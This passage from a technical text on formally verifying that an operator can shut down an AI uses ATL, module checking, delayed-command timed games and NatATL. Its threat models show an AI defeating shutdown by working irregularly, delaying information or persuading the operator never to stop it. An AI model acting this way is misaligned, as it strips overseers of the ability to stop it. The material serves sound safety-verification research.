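⟨⟨operator⟩⟩G(run ∧ ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F stopped)

In the wired model this is true in ATL, since the operator can wait at "run" forever and could press at any time. With irrevocable strategies it is false, because an operator who has committed to waiting forever no longer has a "press" move.

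An engineer also needs a reason before treating the AI's strategy as a promise. In the base model with a reliable line, ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩G ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F stopped becomes true when strategies are irrevocable, because the AI could commit to complying. This doesn't show that the AI has made that commitment.

Module checking also treats the environment's choices as irrevocable. Jamroga and Murano prove that ATL\* therefore cannot reproduce it. Their counterexample translates into two versions of the base model. In one, a single reliable line carries the signal to the AI. In the other, the network sends the signal down either a left or a right line, and the AI may comply or defer on each. Now take the formula from the coin-tossing example, where X means "at the next state", and check it at "sent":

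AX EX stopped ∨ AX EX run

With one line, the model passes module checking, as before. With two lines, the AI can delete "defer" on the left line and "comply" on the right one. Then neither reply is possible on both lines, so the two-line model fails. Yet every ATL\* formula has the same truth value in both models, because the extra line doesn't change what any player can force.

The environment in module checking may also leave several branches open, whereas an ATL strategy picks exactly one move. Suppose one AI decides how to reply while the signal is on its way, and another decides when the signal arrives. The formula AX(AX stopped ∨ AX run) means the reply is already settled when the signal arrives. It is true of the AI that decides early. For the AI that decides late, it is true if the AI commits to one reply and false if it keeps both open. A check that considered only single moves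 would pass both AIs.

For AG EF stopped these differences don't matter, since module checking and ATL agree on it in turn-based games with full information. They become important when an engineer applies module checking to ATL formulas, as Jamroga and Murano (2015) do in *Module Checking of Strategic Ability*. Suppose the operator chooses the left or right line, the AI complies or defers, and a refusal is final. Their counterexample then becomes:

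EX AX stopped → ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F stopped

In words, if the AI has committed to comply on at least one line, the operator can stop the machine. The combined check returns "true" because it searches for the operator's strategy after deleting the AI's unused replies. The strategy can therefore depend on what the AI will do later, so the check in effect replaces ∃x ∀y with ∀y ∃x. The same paper proposes a "proactive" version, in which a strategy may depend only on what has happened so far. The operator then has to pick a line without knowing which one works, and the formula is false.

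### Deadlines and delayed commands

The F in ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F stopped means "at some point", with no limit on how long that takes. To set a deadline, we can write F≤n, meaning "within n steps". After n rounds, the backward search has found exactly the states from which the operator can force shutdown within n steps, so the engineer can check the deadline by stopping the search there. In the wired model, the search first finds "run" in round 3, so ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F≤3 stopped is true at "run" and ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F≤2 stopped is false.

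But steps can take different amounts of time. A timed game adds clocks to the model, so a formula or goal can refer to seconds. In *You May Delay, but Time Will Not*, Larsen and Zimmermann (2025) study timed games in which the controller's commands take effect after a delay. The delay may come from a slow network, a heavy motor or a deliberate safety check.

Their example is a box on a conveyor belt. It spends 8 to 10 seconds in each of four stages. The controller has to kick the box off the belt during the fourth stage, and each kick happens either 13 or 22 seconds after the command. Suppose the box has just entered the second stage. It will reach the fourth stage after 16 to 20 seconds and leave it after 24 to 30, so it is certain to be there between 20 and 24 seconds from now. The controller can safely order a kick with the 22-second delay.

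If each stage lasts 6 to 10 seconds instead, the box may arrive as late as 20 seconds from now or leave as early as 18. Larsen and Zimmermann conclude that the controller then has no winning strategy.

The same can happen to an operator whose machine is safe to stop only at certain points in its work. If the AI controls the pace, it can take away the operator's strategy by working less regularly, without blocking a signal or touching the switch. Delayed information has a similar effect. Larsen and Zimmermann cite an argument that acting late and seeing late are equivalent, so a dashboard that is 22 seconds behind can be as bad as a switch that takes 22 seconds to act.

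They also prove that if any number of commands can be waiting to take effect, no algorithm can decide whether the controller has a winning strategy, even when it has no opponent. The queue of waiting commands can serve as a computer's memory, so the check would again have to solve the halting problem. If the number of waiting commands is limited, the problem becomes decidable, and engineers can translate it into an ordinary timed game for existing tools such as UPPAAL. A stop panel that accepts one command at a time satisfies this condition.

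### Plans that a person can follow

Suppose a panel displays which of fifty modes the AI has put the machine in, and each mode has its own stop code. The operator has full information, so ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F stopped is true. But the strategy is a list of fifty codes, and an operator in a hurry may not be able to carry it out.

In *Natural Strategic Ability*, Jamroga, Malvone and Murano propose a logic called NatATL for cases like this. Its quantifier ⟨⟨C⟩⟩≤k means that coalition C has a successful strategy of complexity at most k. Each member's strategy is an ordered list of rules of the form "if this condition holds, make this move". The player follows the first rule that applies, and the last rule always applies. The complexity is the total number of symbols in the conditions across the whole coalition.

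For the panel with fifty modes, the operator needs fifty rules, one for each code, and each condition contains at least one symbol. If a single symbol identifies each mode, ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩≤50 F stopped is true and ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩≤49 F stopped is false. In the wired model, "always press" needs only one rule, so k = 1 is enough. The limit applies only to the coalition, so the AI may use strategies of any complexity. This asymmetry seems right for shutdown, where a person may face an opponent with far more computing power.

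Jamroga and his co-authors give the example of a ticket machine that satisfies its ATL specification even though the simplest way to buy a ticket involves millions of rules. They would rather require that the customer can get a ticket with a strategy of complexity at most 10. The right limit k for an emergency has to be found empirically, and counting symbols measures difficulty only roughly, since ten familiar rules may be easier to follow than one with an unfamiliar term.

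The logic also covers players with incomplete information, if their conditions refer only to what they know. In the 2019 paper, two robots collect parts from two belts, and a part breaks if it arrives at a belt with no robot. Robot 1 knows which belt it is at but cannot see the other robot. Robot 2 knows only whether the two robots are at the same belt. No part breaks if robot 1 stays put and robot 2 moves whenever they are together. This joint plan has complexity 5, and no plan of complexity 4 works.

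Other extensions model different kinds of effort and risk. *When Natural Strategies Meet Fuzziness and Resource-Bounded Actions (Extended Version)* (2025) gives players limited resources that their actions use up, so a model could account for the long walk to a circuit breaker. *Natural Strategic Ability in Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) adds probabilities, so an engineer could require a simple plan that works with probability at least 0.99.

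Even a simple plan that works every time is no use if the AI persuades the operator never to carry it out. The formula ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F stopped is still true, because it describes what the operator could do and not what they will do. Carey and Everitt's vigilance condition also requires that the person actually requests shutdown when they should expect stopping to be better. To check this, an engineer has to model what the operator believes and how the AI can influence those beliefs, which is much harder than listing the actions available to them.

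### Which refinements are affordable?

Most of these refinements have a version that is feasible to check on a small shutdown model. Some versions make the check too hard to finish, and in those cases a simpler check that does finish is more useful.

| Refinement | Affordable version | Version to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline in steps | any fixed number of steps, with the ordinary backward search | none |
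| Delayed commands | a limit on waiting commands; doubly exponential time in the worst case | unlimited waiting commands: undecidable |
| Hidden information | one operator, or a team that shares everything it sees | a team with different views and full memory: undecidable in general |
| Order of choice | one switch between "there is" and "for all"; polynomial time in the size of the model | many switches, since the number of exponentials grows with them |
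| Commitment, with module checking of ATL | short formulas; polynomial time in the size of the model | long formulas: exponential time |
| Simple strategies | a small, fixed k and no memory; polynomial time in the size of the model | a large k, since the number of possible plans grows exponentially |

Checking a panel with one waiting command and a few states may well be practical, despite the high worst-case complexity of delayed commands. Even ordinary timed games can take exponential time to solve, and engineers have tools for them.

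Designers can often avoid the harder versions of the check by changing the machine. They can display the valid code on the panel, give all the operators the same screen, and let only one command wait at a time. Each change makes the check easier, and the first two also help the people who use the panel. Making the changes only in the model would be a mistake, because the check's result would then apply to a different machine.

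Limiting strategies to simple ones can even make checking easier, because the bound k on their complexity leaves only finitely many to consider. The general problem is undecidable for players with incomplete information and full memory, but Jamroga and colleagues show that checking NatATL needs at most polynomial space.

Even a finite number of candidate plans can be far too many to check one by one. *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (Aruta, Malvone and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the maximum number of candidate plans without memory. With five basic facts, three logical connectives, two moves and k = 5, that maximum is roughly 10²⁴. Checking one plan is easy in comparison, so they use a language model to propose plans and a conventional model checker to test them. On their benchmark of 4,211 problems, the method was correct 92% of the time, and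 it handled models with up to 50 states and coalitions of up to 11 players.

The operator doesn't have to trust the language model that proposes a shutdown plan, because the model checker accepts the plan only if it works against everything the AI could do in the formal model. But if the language model finds no plan that passes, one may still exist.
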